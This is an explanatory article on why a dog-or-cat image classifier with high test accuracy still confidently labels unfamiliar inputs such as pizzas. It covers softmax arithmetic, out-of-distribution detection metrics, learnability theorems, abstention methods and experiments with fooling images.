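# Does a classifier's high accuracy on its task show that it will behave sensibly on unfamiliar inputs?

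## Why a dog-or-cat classifier calls a pizza a dog or a cat

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Engineers usually build one by collecting labelled examples, such as several thousand photographs marked "cat" or "dog", and running a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its labels match the ones on the photographs. The training distribution is the probability distribution that these photographs are drawn from. Before training, the engineers set aside some photographs from the same distribution as a held-out test set. The classifier's task accuracy is the share of the test set that it labels correctly.

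A classifier that gets 1,980 of 2,000 held-out photographs right has a task accuracy of 99%. Every one of those photographs shows a dog or a cat, so the classifier's response to a pizza doesn't affect that figure. A pizza is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning it comes from a source other than the training distribution, and people who try such inputs are often surprised by the results. *Binary classification shows 99% for totally different input*, a post by Sherzod on a programmers' forum, describes a dog-and-cat classifier that worked "perfectly" on its two classes but gave outputs close to 0 or 1 for people and nature scenes, where Sherzod had expected about 0.5. In *Bird/Forest classifier predicts "Bird" for unrelated images*, a learner on another forum described a bird-or-forest classifier that labelled a car and a book "bird" with over 99% confidence. These anecdotes from two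 small projects show that such errors happen, and the arithmetic behind the classifier's output explains why.

### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as 150,528 numbers, three per pixel for the strength of red, green and blue. Layers of arithmetic turn these into a much shorter list of perhaps 512 numbers, which researchers call features. Some features track things a person could name, such as pointed ears, but many do not. The last layer computes two weighted sums of the features, one with weights for "cat" and one with weights for "dog". These sums are called logits and can be any number, positive or negative.

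The softmax formula then converts the logits into probabilities. With c for the cat logit and d for the dog logit:

P(cat) = e^c / (e^c + e^d)

P(dog) = e^d / (e^c + e^d)

Both results are positive and share a denominator, so they add up to (e^c + e^d) / (e^c + e^d), which is 1 for any c and d. The classifier returns the label with the larger probability and reports that probability as its confidence. No pair of logits can make both probabilities low, so no output means "neither". The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* states the assumption behind this, which is that each example belongs to exactly one class. The assumption is true of photographs that show a single dog or cat. It is false for a photograph of a pizza, but the classifier applies the same formula and still labels the pizza a dog or a cat.

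Suppose the pizza produces logits of 3.2 for cat and 0.4 for dog. The exponentials are 24.5 and 1.5, and 24.5 divided by their sum gives 94.3% "cat". Now suppose a photograph of a real cat produces 12.0 and 9.2. The exponentials are far larger, about 162,755 and 9,897, yet the answer is again 94.3%. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by e^c shows why:

P(cat) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c − d))

With two classes, the softmax probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, which is 2.8 in both cases, so the probabilities are the same. If real cats typically get a cat logit near 12, a logit near 3 is a hint that neither class fits, but the probabilities don't show this.

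*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example of the same problem. Its network, which sorted small photographs into ten classes of animals and vehicles, gave a familiar image a confidence of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99. A score that keeps the overall level of the logits, the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, was 11.19 for the familiar image and 7.11 for the house number. For the invented cat and pizza above, the same score would be 12.06 and 3.26. The real pair shows that a working network can contain information that its confidence figure lacks, though one pair is little evidence of how often the level of the logits helps.

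Adding a third entry with a fixed logit would make the probabilities depend on the level of the other two logits again. With "neither" fixed at 6, the pizza would come out as 94% "neither" and the cat as 0.2% "neither". The value 6 works here because it was easy to pick with both images in view, but an engineer has to choose a number, or train a third class, before the classifier is given any pizza images.

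### Why training does not supply the missing distinction

For each training photograph, the training procedure computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. It then changes the network's numbers slightly to make the loss smaller. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 94.3% for a photograph of a cat, the loss is 0.06. If it gave "cat" only 5.7%, the loss would be 2.86. *Softmax Regression* shows that training pushes each logit in proportion to the difference between its target and its predicted probability. For the cat at 94.3%, the push is 0.057 upward on the cat logit and 0.057 downward on the dog logit.

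These pressures are always equal and opposite, so changing the features in a way that raises or lowers both logits by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The gradient that reaches the features from the last layer is always a multiple of the cat weights minus the dog weights. Training therefore favours features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the loss has no term for features that distinguish pets from food.

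The pair (12.0, 9.2) is therefore an example made up for teaching. In a two-class model without intermediate layers, gradient descent (the standard method of making these small changes) never alters the sum of the cat weights and the dog weights, as an exercise in the same chapter asks students to show. If both sets of weights start at zero, each logit is always the negative of the other. A confidence of 94.3% then always comes from logits of 1.4 and −1.4, for cat and pizza alike, so there is no difference between the two images for softmax to discard. The real pair from Liu and colleagues came from a ten-class network, where images with the same confidence can more easily have different logits.

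The training loss also keeps falling as a network becomes more confident in answers it already gets right. Once the network classifies all its training photographs correctly, multiplying the last layer's weights and constants by any number above 1 lowers the loss without changing any label. K. Frank, who answered Sherzod on the forum and called the answer speculative, explained that training rewards the network for being certain about dogs and cats but doesn't penalize it for being certain about a person with a vaguely dog-like face, because no such picture was in the training data.

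The network computes the same features and weighted sums for a pizza as for a cat or a dog. If orange patches happened to be more common among the training cats than the training dogs, a feature that responds to orange will add to the cat logit, and a pizza has plenty of orange. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note that a cat-dog classifier may confidently mislabel an airplane if the image contains features that separate cats from dogs, however little it resembles either. They also trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs, which do resemble cats. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so the dogs' features largely overlapped the cats', and a rule that measured distance from the familiar features did barely better than guessing at picking out the dogs.

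This argument shows only that training need not produce the missing distinction. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) trained a network on six classes and tracked the overall size of its features during training. The features of test images from those six classes grew much larger than those of images from classes the network had never seen, even though it wasn't trained to produce this difference. Training can therefore produce some evidence of unfamiliarity as a by-product, but Vaze and colleagues also found that softmax cancels much of it.

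### The label, the confidence and what happens next

"The classifier thinks a pizza is a cat" runs together several claims that have different causes.

A closed-set classifier must give every input a label from its list, so a program that returns the label with the higher of two scores will return "cat" or "dog" for a pizza, a blank wall or static. This is true whether the classifier's accuracy on its task is 60% or 100%. Removing softmax does not change this by itself. *Teacher-Explorer-Student Learning* (2021) uses a separate yes-or-no score for each class, so all the scores can be low at once, but a program that still picks the highest will label the pizza "cat" or "dog".

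Because the probabilities must sum to 1, the largest must be at least 50% with two classes, 10% with ten, and 0.1% with a thousand. This doesn't force high confidence, although *Unified Classification and Rejection* (2023) argues that it leaves an outlier with a high probability for one known class. A pizza with equal logits would get 50% for each pet, as Sherzod had hoped. Such an even split is uncommon because the exponential grows so fast, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). A logit difference of 2.8 already gives 94%, and 4.6 gives 99%. How high the confidence actually goes on unfamiliar images has to be measured by experiment, though far enough from the training data it can be proved.

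The people who build a system decide what it does with the classifier's label. A photo album can file the pizza under "cats", send every image below some confidence to a person, or run a separate check for food. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes one such design, motivated partly by fire and smoke detection, where fog or steam can set off a false alarm. The system checks whether the input is familiar and, if so, whether the predicted label can be trusted. Each check has its own score and threshold, and the system acts on a label only when both scores pass. On this view, accepting a pizza and accepting a wrong label for a real dog are both failures of the whole system, even though the network has done nothing unusual in either case.

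### What sensible behaviour would look like

Whether an answer is sensible depends on the kind of unfamiliarity. A pizza belongs to an unknown class, so neither label is correct. Researchers call this semantic shift. In covariate shift, a label is still correct but the input looks different from the training photographs, as with a cartoon cat. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent, so an input can have both, as a cartoon pizza would.

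The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) holds that a model should make no prediction when an input belongs to an unknown class. In practice, the classifier should abstain from giving any known label, or at least report a confidence low enough for a person or another program to discount the label. It should normally still label a changed input correctly. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard set of tests for this field, uses the example of a blurry dog, which a good classifier should still call a dog.

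Those aims can conflict, because a rule strict enough to reject every pizza may also reject the cartoon cats. Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether a model should cope with images from new conditions or flag them. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that many real uses are better served by a model that copes with images from a different hospital than by one that merely flags them. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* argues for flagging, because a system running at night may perform worse even if it meets only familiar categories, and its operators would want a warning. Researchers also use the terms differently. Zhang and colleagues count blurry dogs as in-distribution because the label still applies, whereas other researchers call the same images OOD.

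Some unknown classes, called near OOD, resemble the training classes, as a wolf resembles a dog. Others, called far OOD, look nothing like them, as with the pizza. Researchers usually expect near inputs to be harder to detect, but the boundary between near and far is loose. For their largest test, with a thousand familiar classes, Zhang and colleagues stopped defining the boundary by meaning and instead sorted the image collections by how difficult they were for existing detectors. They put the nature-photograph collection iNaturalist in the far group, while the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists it as near. "Near OOD" figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

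### The confidence threshold and how to score it

An OOD detector gives each input a score and rejects the input as unfamiliar if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The simplest detector uses the classifier's own confidence as the score, accepting the label if confidence is at least, say, 0.95 and abstaining otherwise. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this as the baseline for later methods to beat. They claimed that familiar and correctly labelled images tend to get higher confidence than unfamiliar ones. They didn't claim that a confidence of 94% means a 94% chance of being right, and they called the figure misleading when viewed in isolation. The rule fails when unfamiliar images don't rank lower, as in the worked example, where the cat and the pizza both have 94.3% confidence and no threshold can accept one and reject the other.

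Researchers commonly use two measures of a detector's quality. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the detector ranks a random familiar input as more familiar than a random OOD one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so a lower value is better.

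A small invented test shows how they work. Take 20 photographs of pets, of which 18 get a confidence of 0.98, one gets 0.90 and one gets 0.70. Then add five images from unknown classes:

| Image | Confidence | Pets with higher confidence (of 20) | Accepted at 0.90 or above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0.99 | 0 | Yes |
| Pizza | 0.94 | 18 | Yes |
| Bicycle | 0.85 | 19 | No |
| Book | 0.65 | 20 | No |
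| Car | 0.55 | 20 | No |

Pairing each of the 20 pets with each of the five unknown images gives 100 pairs. The classifier is more confident about the pet in 77 of them, so the AUROC is 0.77. Accepting 95% of the pets, or 19 of the 20, puts the confidence threshold at 0.90. Two of the five unknown images, the wolf and the pizza, also pass this threshold, so FPR@95 is 40%.

A detector can have a good AUROC and a poor FPR@95. When Liu and colleagues applied the plain confidence rule to their ten-class network, its AUROC averaged 0.91 over six collections of unfamiliar images, but it still accepted an average of 51% of those images at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. Readers also need to check which group a paper counts as positive. The definitions above use familiar inputs, while Zhang and colleagues use OOD inputs. Swapping the groups leaves AUROC unchanged, but FPR@95 becomes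 the share of familiar inputs wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs.

Li, Lu and colleagues object to the confidence rule itself, however confidence is scored. Confidence reflects how strongly the network favors one known label over the others, not whether the input is familiar. A photograph of a dog and a cat on the same sofa may well get 50% for each label, even though it is familiar. They tested this on networks with a thousand classes, using familiar photographs to which more than one label applied. Confidence and similar scores distinguished these photographs from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only around 0.6.

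## What test accuracy proves mathematically, and for which inputs

A classifier that labels all 10,000 of its held-out photographs correctly may still have some probability e of mislabelling a new photograph from the training distribution. The chance of 10,000 correct answers in a row is then (1 − e)^10,000, which equals 0.05 when e is about 0.03%. If e were higher, the classifier would get a perfect score less than one time in twenty, so the engineers can say with 95% confidence that e is below about 0.03%. For the classifier with 1,980 right answers out of 2,000, a similar calculation puts the true accuracy, 1 − e, between about 98.5% and 99.4%.

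The calculation holds only if the test photographs are independent and the engineers finalized the classifier before they saw the results. If they try 100 classifiers on the same 10,000 photographs and keep one with a perfect score, the simplest correction raises the limit from 0.03% to about 0.08%.

The guarantee also requires test photographs from the same distribution as the inputs the engineers care about. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) points out that most machine-learning research assumes a single fixed distribution for training and testing. Even then, the guarantee covers only average accuracy. Suppose one image in 10,000 from the training distribution were a pizza, and the classifier got every pizza wrong. About 37% of test sets of 10,000 images drawn from that distribution would contain no pizza, and the classifier could score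 100% on any of them.

### Two rules that agree on every pet

Rule A labels an image "cat" if it shows a cat and "dog" otherwise. Rule B labels an image "dog" if it shows a dog and "cat" otherwise. On photographs of a single cat or dog, both rules are always right, so both have a task accuracy of 100% on a test set of any size. On pizzas they always disagree, because Rule A labels every pizza "dog" and Rule B labels every pizza "cat". Engineers therefore can't use task accuracy to determine which of the two rules they have.

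Test accuracy can't distinguish a sensible rule from these two either. A third rule that matched them on pets and abstained on everything else would also score 100%. Changing a classifier's logits only on images that the training distribution never produces could make its confidence 50% on every pizza, or 99.9%, without affecting its test accuracy.

Accuracy alone is not enough to show that a classifier will behave sensibly on unfamiliar inputs. Any further assurance has to come from knowing how the classifier was built or from testing it on other inputs. Nobody wrote these invented rules into a neural network, and training may tend to produce some rules rather than others. The argument doesn't rule this out. But researchers have trained networks with equal accuracy that behave differently on changed inputs, so the problem also occurs with rules that networks learn.

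### The ceiling when unknown classes turn up

Suppose that a share p of the images a deployed classifier receives belongs to unknown classes. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) models deployment as a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in an unknown proportion, with one extra label for everything unfamiliar. A closed-set classifier never returns the extra label, so it gets every unfamiliar input wrong. If its accuracy on familiar inputs is a, its accuracy on all inputs is (1 − p) × a, which is at most 1 − p. For example, if a is 99% and p is 10%, its overall accuracy is 89.1%, and making no mistakes on familiar inputs would raise that only to 90%.

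Letting the classifier abstain removes this ceiling, but can also make it reject images it would have labeled correctly. Suppose a detector rejects half of the unknown images and, wrongly, a random 5% of the pets. With p at 10%, the share of right responses is 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 89.6%, barely above the 89.1% without the detector. With p at 5%, the detector lowers the share from 94.1% to 91.8%. Whether the detector is worth using depends on p, which can't be estimated from photographs of pets, and on how much worse a wrong label is than a needless refusal.

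### A bound for changed distributions

The sampling guarantee has a well-known extension to inputs from a different distribution. Ben-David and colleagues call the training distribution the source and the new one the target. They consider a family of rules that give one of two labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h in the family satisfies:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ D + 4 √[(2d log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ

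- ε_T(h) is the rule's error rate on the target, and ε_S(h) is its error rate on the source, which a held-out test estimates.
- D measures how different the two distributions look to this family of rules. The learner takes m unlabelled inputs from each distribution and finds the pair of rules whose rate of disagreement differs most between the two samples. Half of D is that difference, so ½ D lies between 0 and 1.
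- The square-root term allows for sampling error. Here d is a measure of the family's flexibility called the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination.
- λ is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single rule in the family achieves.

The proof compares h with the rule that achieves λ. If both are accurate on the source, they mostly agree there. D limits how much more often they can disagree on the target. Since the comparison rule makes few errors on the target, this also limits h's errors there.

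This bound can be informative for changed inputs such as cartoon cats. With a source error of 1%, a ½ D of 10% and a λ of 2%, the target error is at most 13% plus the sampling term. But the sampling term can be large. For a very simple family with d = 10 and δ = 5%, it adds 57 percentage points with 10,000 images from each distribution, and still adds 7 with a million from each.

The bound gives no information about pizzas. Strictly speaking, its two-label model does not cover them, but one can count either answer as an error. Every rule that answers only "dog" or "cat" then has a target error of 100%, so λ is at least 1. The right-hand side is therefore at least 100% whatever the task accuracy, and no error rate can exceed that. If the family contains Rules A and B, ½ D is also at its maximum, because the two rules never disagree on pets and always disagree on pizzas. Ben-David and colleagues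 conclude more generally that when no rule does well on both distributions, there is no hope of finding a good target rule by training on the source alone.

### Confidence far from the training data

Test accuracy doesn't determine how confident a classifier will be when it mislabels an input. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the confidence of ReLU networks, a very common type, approaches 100% on inputs far enough from the training data.

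A ReLU outputs positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of ReLUs and weighted sums is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant. The theorem assumes that no two classes have exactly the same weights in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Under that assumption, multiplying all the numbers in almost any input x by a large enough factor α brings the confidence as close to 100% as one likes.

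The proof follows the input as α grows:

1. The scaled input αx moves away from zero in a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't enter it again. There are finitely many regions, so the line must eventually stay in one for good.
2. In that last region, each logit equals α times a slope plus a constant. Unless two classes tie for the steepest slope, which happens only for exceptional inputs, one class pulls ahead of all the others at a steady rate.
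3. Softmax turns a growing lead into a probability that approaches 1. If the cat logit's lead over the dog logit is 0.5 × α, the confidence is 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20.

The proof doesn't use task accuracy. Rejecting low-confidence predictions doesn't catch these inputs, and temperature scaling, a common adjustment that divides all the logits by a constant, only delays the effect. The result depends on the type of network. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose logits depend on the distance to each training example, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the training data.

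Pixel values have a maximum, usually written as 1, so an image can't be brightened indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images. They therefore scaled up images of random noise until four networks reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Then they forced the pixel values back into the valid range. On each network, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still got a confidence above 95%. This experimental result for deliberately scaled noise doesn't automatically carry over to a photograph of a pizza, and networks grow less confident on some strange images.

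### Chow's rule for abstaining

One remedy is to let the classifier abstain when it is unsure. Chi-Keung Chow studied this for character recognition in 1957 and set out the trade-off between errors and abstentions in 1970. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains, Chow's approach is to assign a loss to errors and choose the strategy with the lowest expected loss.

Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 1, abstaining has a loss of r, and a right label has a loss of 0. If the more probable class for an image has probability q, choosing that class has an expected loss of 1 − q. The classifier should therefore abstain whenever 1 − q is greater than r. With r = 0.1, it answers only when q is at least 90%. Because this rule minimizes the expected loss for each image, no other rule has a lower expected loss overall.

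*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule gives the best trade-off only if the estimated probabilities are correct, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes to handle errors in them.

Pizzas cause trouble even when the probabilities are exact. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common in the training distribution. The probability that an image shows a cat is then

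P(cat | x) = f(x | cat) / [f(x | cat) + f(x | dog)]

where f(x | cat) measures how often photographs of cats look like x. A blurred animal that is equally typical of both classes gets 50%, and Chow's rule correctly abstains. Now take an image that is wildly untypical of both, with a value of 10^−30 for cats and 10^−33 for dogs. The formula gives 99.9% "cat", so the rule answers. The division has removed the fact that both values are tiny, much as softmax removes the overall level of the logits. If both values are exactly zero, the formula is 0/0 and gives no probability at all.

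Chow's rule could handle images of pizza if it had a third class, "neither", and we knew how often that class occurs and what range of images it includes. Photographs of cats and dogs provide none of this information.

### When nobody can learn to detect unknown classes

Fang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that, under broad conditions, no learner can work out from the pets alone what to reject. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the 2024 version extends it.

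In this set-up, the learner receives labelled familiar inputs and picks a rule from a fixed family. Each rule can return a known label or "unknown". A situation consists of a distribution of familiar inputs, a distribution of unfamiliar inputs and the proportions in which the two occur. Detection of unfamiliar inputs is learnable over a collection of situations if the learner's expected error approaches the lowest error that any rule in the family achieves as the training sample grows. The rate of approach must hold for every situation in the collection.

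One obstacle is overlap. Some images of huskies could equally well be images of wolves. If wolves are rare in deployment, the best response to such an image is "dog", and if they are common it is "unknown". The training photographs contain no information about how common wolves will be, so no learner can choose correctly in both cases. Fang and colleagues proved that detection is not learnable if three conditions hold:

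- The collection includes a situation where the familiar and unfamiliar distributions overlap, in every possible proportion.
- Rules in the family can get the error on the familiar inputs as close to zero as one likes.
- Rules in the family, possibly different ones, can do the same on the unfamiliar inputs.

If the collection contains every possible situation, detection is not learnable for any family with at least two different patterns of acceptance and rejection.

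Even without overlap, detection remains unlearnable over all situations of this kind if some rule in the family rejects each possible input, the family's patterns of acceptance and rejection have a finite VC dimension, and there is no limit on how many inputs its rules can accept. Networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension, which normally makes ordinary classification learnable. For detection, it is part of the obstacle because the unfamiliar inputs may be scattered among the familiar ones in any pattern, and a family of limited flexibility can't reproduce every pattern.

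Detecting unfamiliar inputs is technically learnable for digital photographs when there is one familiar class, because only finitely many photographs are possible. A learner could memorize its training images and reject everything else. With enough training images, this would satisfy the definition of learnability, but the sample would have to be large compared with the number of images that could occur. Fang and colleagues prove that in this setting, under mild conditions, detection is learnable only if the family of classifiers the learner chooses from includes every pattern of acceptance and rejection, except possibly the one that rejects everything.

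Scoring detectors by AUROC instead of by errors doesn't help much. Suppose a family of scoring rules contains, for every input, a rule that ranks that input as the least familiar, and that the family's pairwise rankings have VC dimension d. Then, when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection is not learnable once the number of possible inputs reaches (28d + 14) log(14d + 7). For d = 10, this is only about 1,470 inputs.

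These theorems rule out a universal method, but they don't show that a particular detector will fail on pizzas. Fang and colleagues also proved when detection is learnable for bounded inputs and a finite number of possible familiar distributions. It is learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution and any margin, however small, some rule in the family comes within that margin of the best possible error on both the familiar inputs and every unfamiliar distribution in the collection. The excess error can then shrink at a rate of nearly 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. Such a rule is easier to imagine for pets and pizzas than for dogs and wolves, and Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable when the unfamiliar images clearly differ in both content and style.

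Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory highly pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that several of the negative results become positive if the theory doesn't require one learning rate to cover every situation. This weaker guarantee is less useful to an engineer who has to decide in advance how many photographs to collect.

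### What unlabelled inputs and abstention restore

The impossibility results assume a learner with no information about the inputs it will meet. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the learner an unlabeled sample of those inputs and lets it abstain. This set-up, PQ learning, is named after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q, which may differ in any way. The paper assumes that the same correct rule labels inputs from both distributions, and that this rule belongs to a known family with VC dimension d.

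The Rejectron algorithm starts with a rule h that fits all n training examples. It then looks for another rule in the family that also fits them but disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the unlabelled test inputs. If it finds one, it rejects every test input on which the two disagree and searches again among the rest. Each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so the algorithm runs for at most 1/ε rounds. When the search fails, the accepted inputs that h gets wrong make up at most a share ε of all test inputs. Otherwise the search would have found the correct rule, which also fits the training examples.

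The guarantee for future inputs is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, both of these hold:

- the share of inputs from Q that the classifier accepts and mislabels is at most 2ε*;
- the share of inputs from P that it rejects is at most ε*;

where ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n, and n is both the number of labelled training examples and the number of unlabelled test inputs. With d = 10, a million of each and δ = 5%, ε* is about 3.4%. The dependence on √(d/n) is slower than the d/n of ordinary learning, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some families no method can do better. The guarantee doesn't limit rejections on Q. If Q contains nothing but pizzas, the classifier may reject everything, which is what it should do.

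A pizza violates the assumption that every input has a correct label from the list, but the reasoning still extends to pizzas if the family contains both Rule A and Rule B. Both rules fit every training photograph, so when Rejectron stops, h disagrees with each of them on at most a share ε of the accepted test images. Rule A labels every pizza a dog and Rule B labels every pizza a cat, so h disagrees with at least one of them on every pizza. Accepted pizzas therefore make up at most 2ε of the test images.

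Both abstention and the unlabelled inputs are necessary. A classifier that can't abstain has to guess on inputs unlike anything in its training data. If it is trained without the unlabelled inputs, an adversary can find one image that it accepts and mislabels, and submit that image thousands of times. Goldwasser and colleagues tried this with handwritten letters, adding imperceptible changes to the copies. SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain using only training data, had an error rate of 0.81% on a test set in which half the letters were unfamiliar capitals, but 76.78% on the set with repeated mistakes. A simple version of their approach, which trains a second classifier to tell training images from test images, kept both errors and needless rejections low on both sets.

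The guarantees weaken when no rule in the family is perfect. If the best rule is wrong on 1% of both distributions, Goldwasser and colleagues' lower bound means that no method can guarantee an error rate and a rejection rate both below about 3.5%. Rejectron also has to find the best-fitting rule in the family, which can take impractically long even for simple families.

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, found faster methods by letting the learner reject the whole test set instead of abstaining on single inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner accepts the test set, its classifier's error on that set is at most ε. If the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner must accept the test set with probability at least 1 − δ. By the same argument as before, if Rules A and B are both in the family,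 the learner can't reliably accept a test set in which pizzas make up more than a 2ε fraction of the inputs.

One of their methods compares averages of the input numbers, and of products of several of them, between the training and test inputs, and raises an alarm if any average differs too much. The methods need strong assumptions about the training distribution but none about the test distribution. The table gives some of the results, including two from later papers. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) is one, and *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026), which returns to abstaining on single inputs, is the other. N is how many numbers make up one input.

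| Family of rules | Assumed training distribution | Response to unfamiliar inputs | Running time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat boundaries (halfspaces), one of which fits all the data | Standard Gaussian | Alarm | N^O(log(1/ε)) | Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform over strings of +1 and −1 | Alarm | N^O(log(s/ε)) | Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan |
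| Networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units | Bounded, with well-behaved tails (hypercontractive) | Alarm | Polynomial | *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* |
| "Or" combinations of s "and" conditions (DNF formulas) | Uniform over strings of +1 and −1 | Abstain on single inputs | N^O(log² s), for constant error and rejection rates | Chandrasekaran and colleagues |

The previous best time for the last row was about N^√s, which is far slower for large s.

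Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, showed that any efficient alarm method that works for every training distribution can be converted into an efficient method for abstaining on single inputs. The conversion also carries over a hardness result. Without assumptions about the training distribution, even flat boundaries are as hard to handle as a long-standing open problem in learning theory that researchers widely believe to be intractable. Klivans, Patel and colleagues get around this for flat boundaries by letting the learner, before the test inputs arrive, request labels for inputs it chooses.

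Photographs of pets don't follow a Gaussian distribution, and modern image networks are much more flexible than the families in the table. Rejectron's guarantee needs no particular training distribution, but with a million training images it is already vacuous at a VC dimension of 10,000, and large image networks typically have a far higher one. Rejectron also needs a sample of future photographs, which a phone app that labels each photograph on arrival doesn't have. For such cases, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking afterward. An offensive-image detector, for example, could classify uploads immediately, then run the rejection step once a day and send the rejected images to a person to review.

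## Experiments with inputs that belong to none of the classes

No theorem predicts how a trained network will respond to an image that belongs to none of its classes, so researchers have tested networks on such images and recorded the labels and the confidence. Networks are usually less confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, but some label static as a digit with near-certainty.

### Images evolved to fool a network

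Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that people can't recognise but that a network labels with high confidence. Their evolutionary algorithm started with random images, altered one at random and ran it through the network. If the altered image got a higher probability for some class than any earlier image, the algorithm kept it as the best so far for that class. One version altered individual pixels, which produced images like television static. The other altered a formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns.

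Both versions quickly fooled a network that classified handwritten digits with an error rate of only 0.94%. Within 50 generations, there were static-like images for every digit that the network classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. Static-like images worked less well on a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in a thousand classes. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence was 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image at 99% or above. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, similar to the network's confidence on natural photographs.

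Many of the patterned images contain some features of the object named in their label. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the algorithm only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, so it doesn't need to produce a whole baseball. Many images repeat one element, and deleting some of the copies often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly.

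Dogs and cats were among the hardest classes to fool. This may be because ImageNet has so many photographs of them, or because it has separate classes for so many breeds. A pattern that raises the score of one spaniel also raises the score of another, and softmax splits the probability between them. If the number of breeds is the reason, a classifier with only the labels "dog" and "cat" wouldn't have this protection.

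These images show that confident errors exist, but they are poor evidence of how often ordinary pictures cause them, because the search used the network's own output thousands of times. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained the digit network with the fooling images as an extra class, the algorithm still found new ones, even after many rounds of retraining. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reports that a confidence threshold helps somewhat with unknown classes but does not solve the problem of fooling images. This is to be expected, since the search selects images that the network classifies with high confidence.

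### Lower confidence on average

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested networks on unfamiliar inputs that nobody had tuned to fool them. The table gives some of their image results. The AUROC column is for the plain confidence rule.

| Familiar classes | Unfamiliar images | Mean confidence on unfamiliar images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 handwritten digits | Other handwritten characters | 86% | 0.96 |
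| 10 handwritten digits | Printed characters | 92% | 0.85 |
| 10 handwritten digits | Random (Gaussian) noise | 91% | 0.90 |
| 10 kinds of animals and vehicles | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 0.95 |
| 10 kinds of animals and vehicles | Random (Gaussian) noise | 77% | 0.97 |
| 100 kinds of objects | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 0.91 |
| 100 kinds of objects | Random (Gaussian) noise | 77% | 0.88 |

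The digit network was 98.3% accurate on its task, but its average confidence on pure noise was 91%. The AUROC was still 0.90 because the network was usually even more confident about real digits. Results for text were similar but less uniform. A classifier trained on 15 newsgroup topics had an average confidence of 65% on posts from five other topics, with an AUROC of 0.75.

Most of the unfamiliar images in these tests came from a different collection, so they differed from the training images in style as well as subject. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021) argue in *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?* that such tests are too simple. They built a harder test by grouping ImageNet's own classes according to a network's features, then treating 266 classes from one side of the grouping as known and 266 from the other as unknown.

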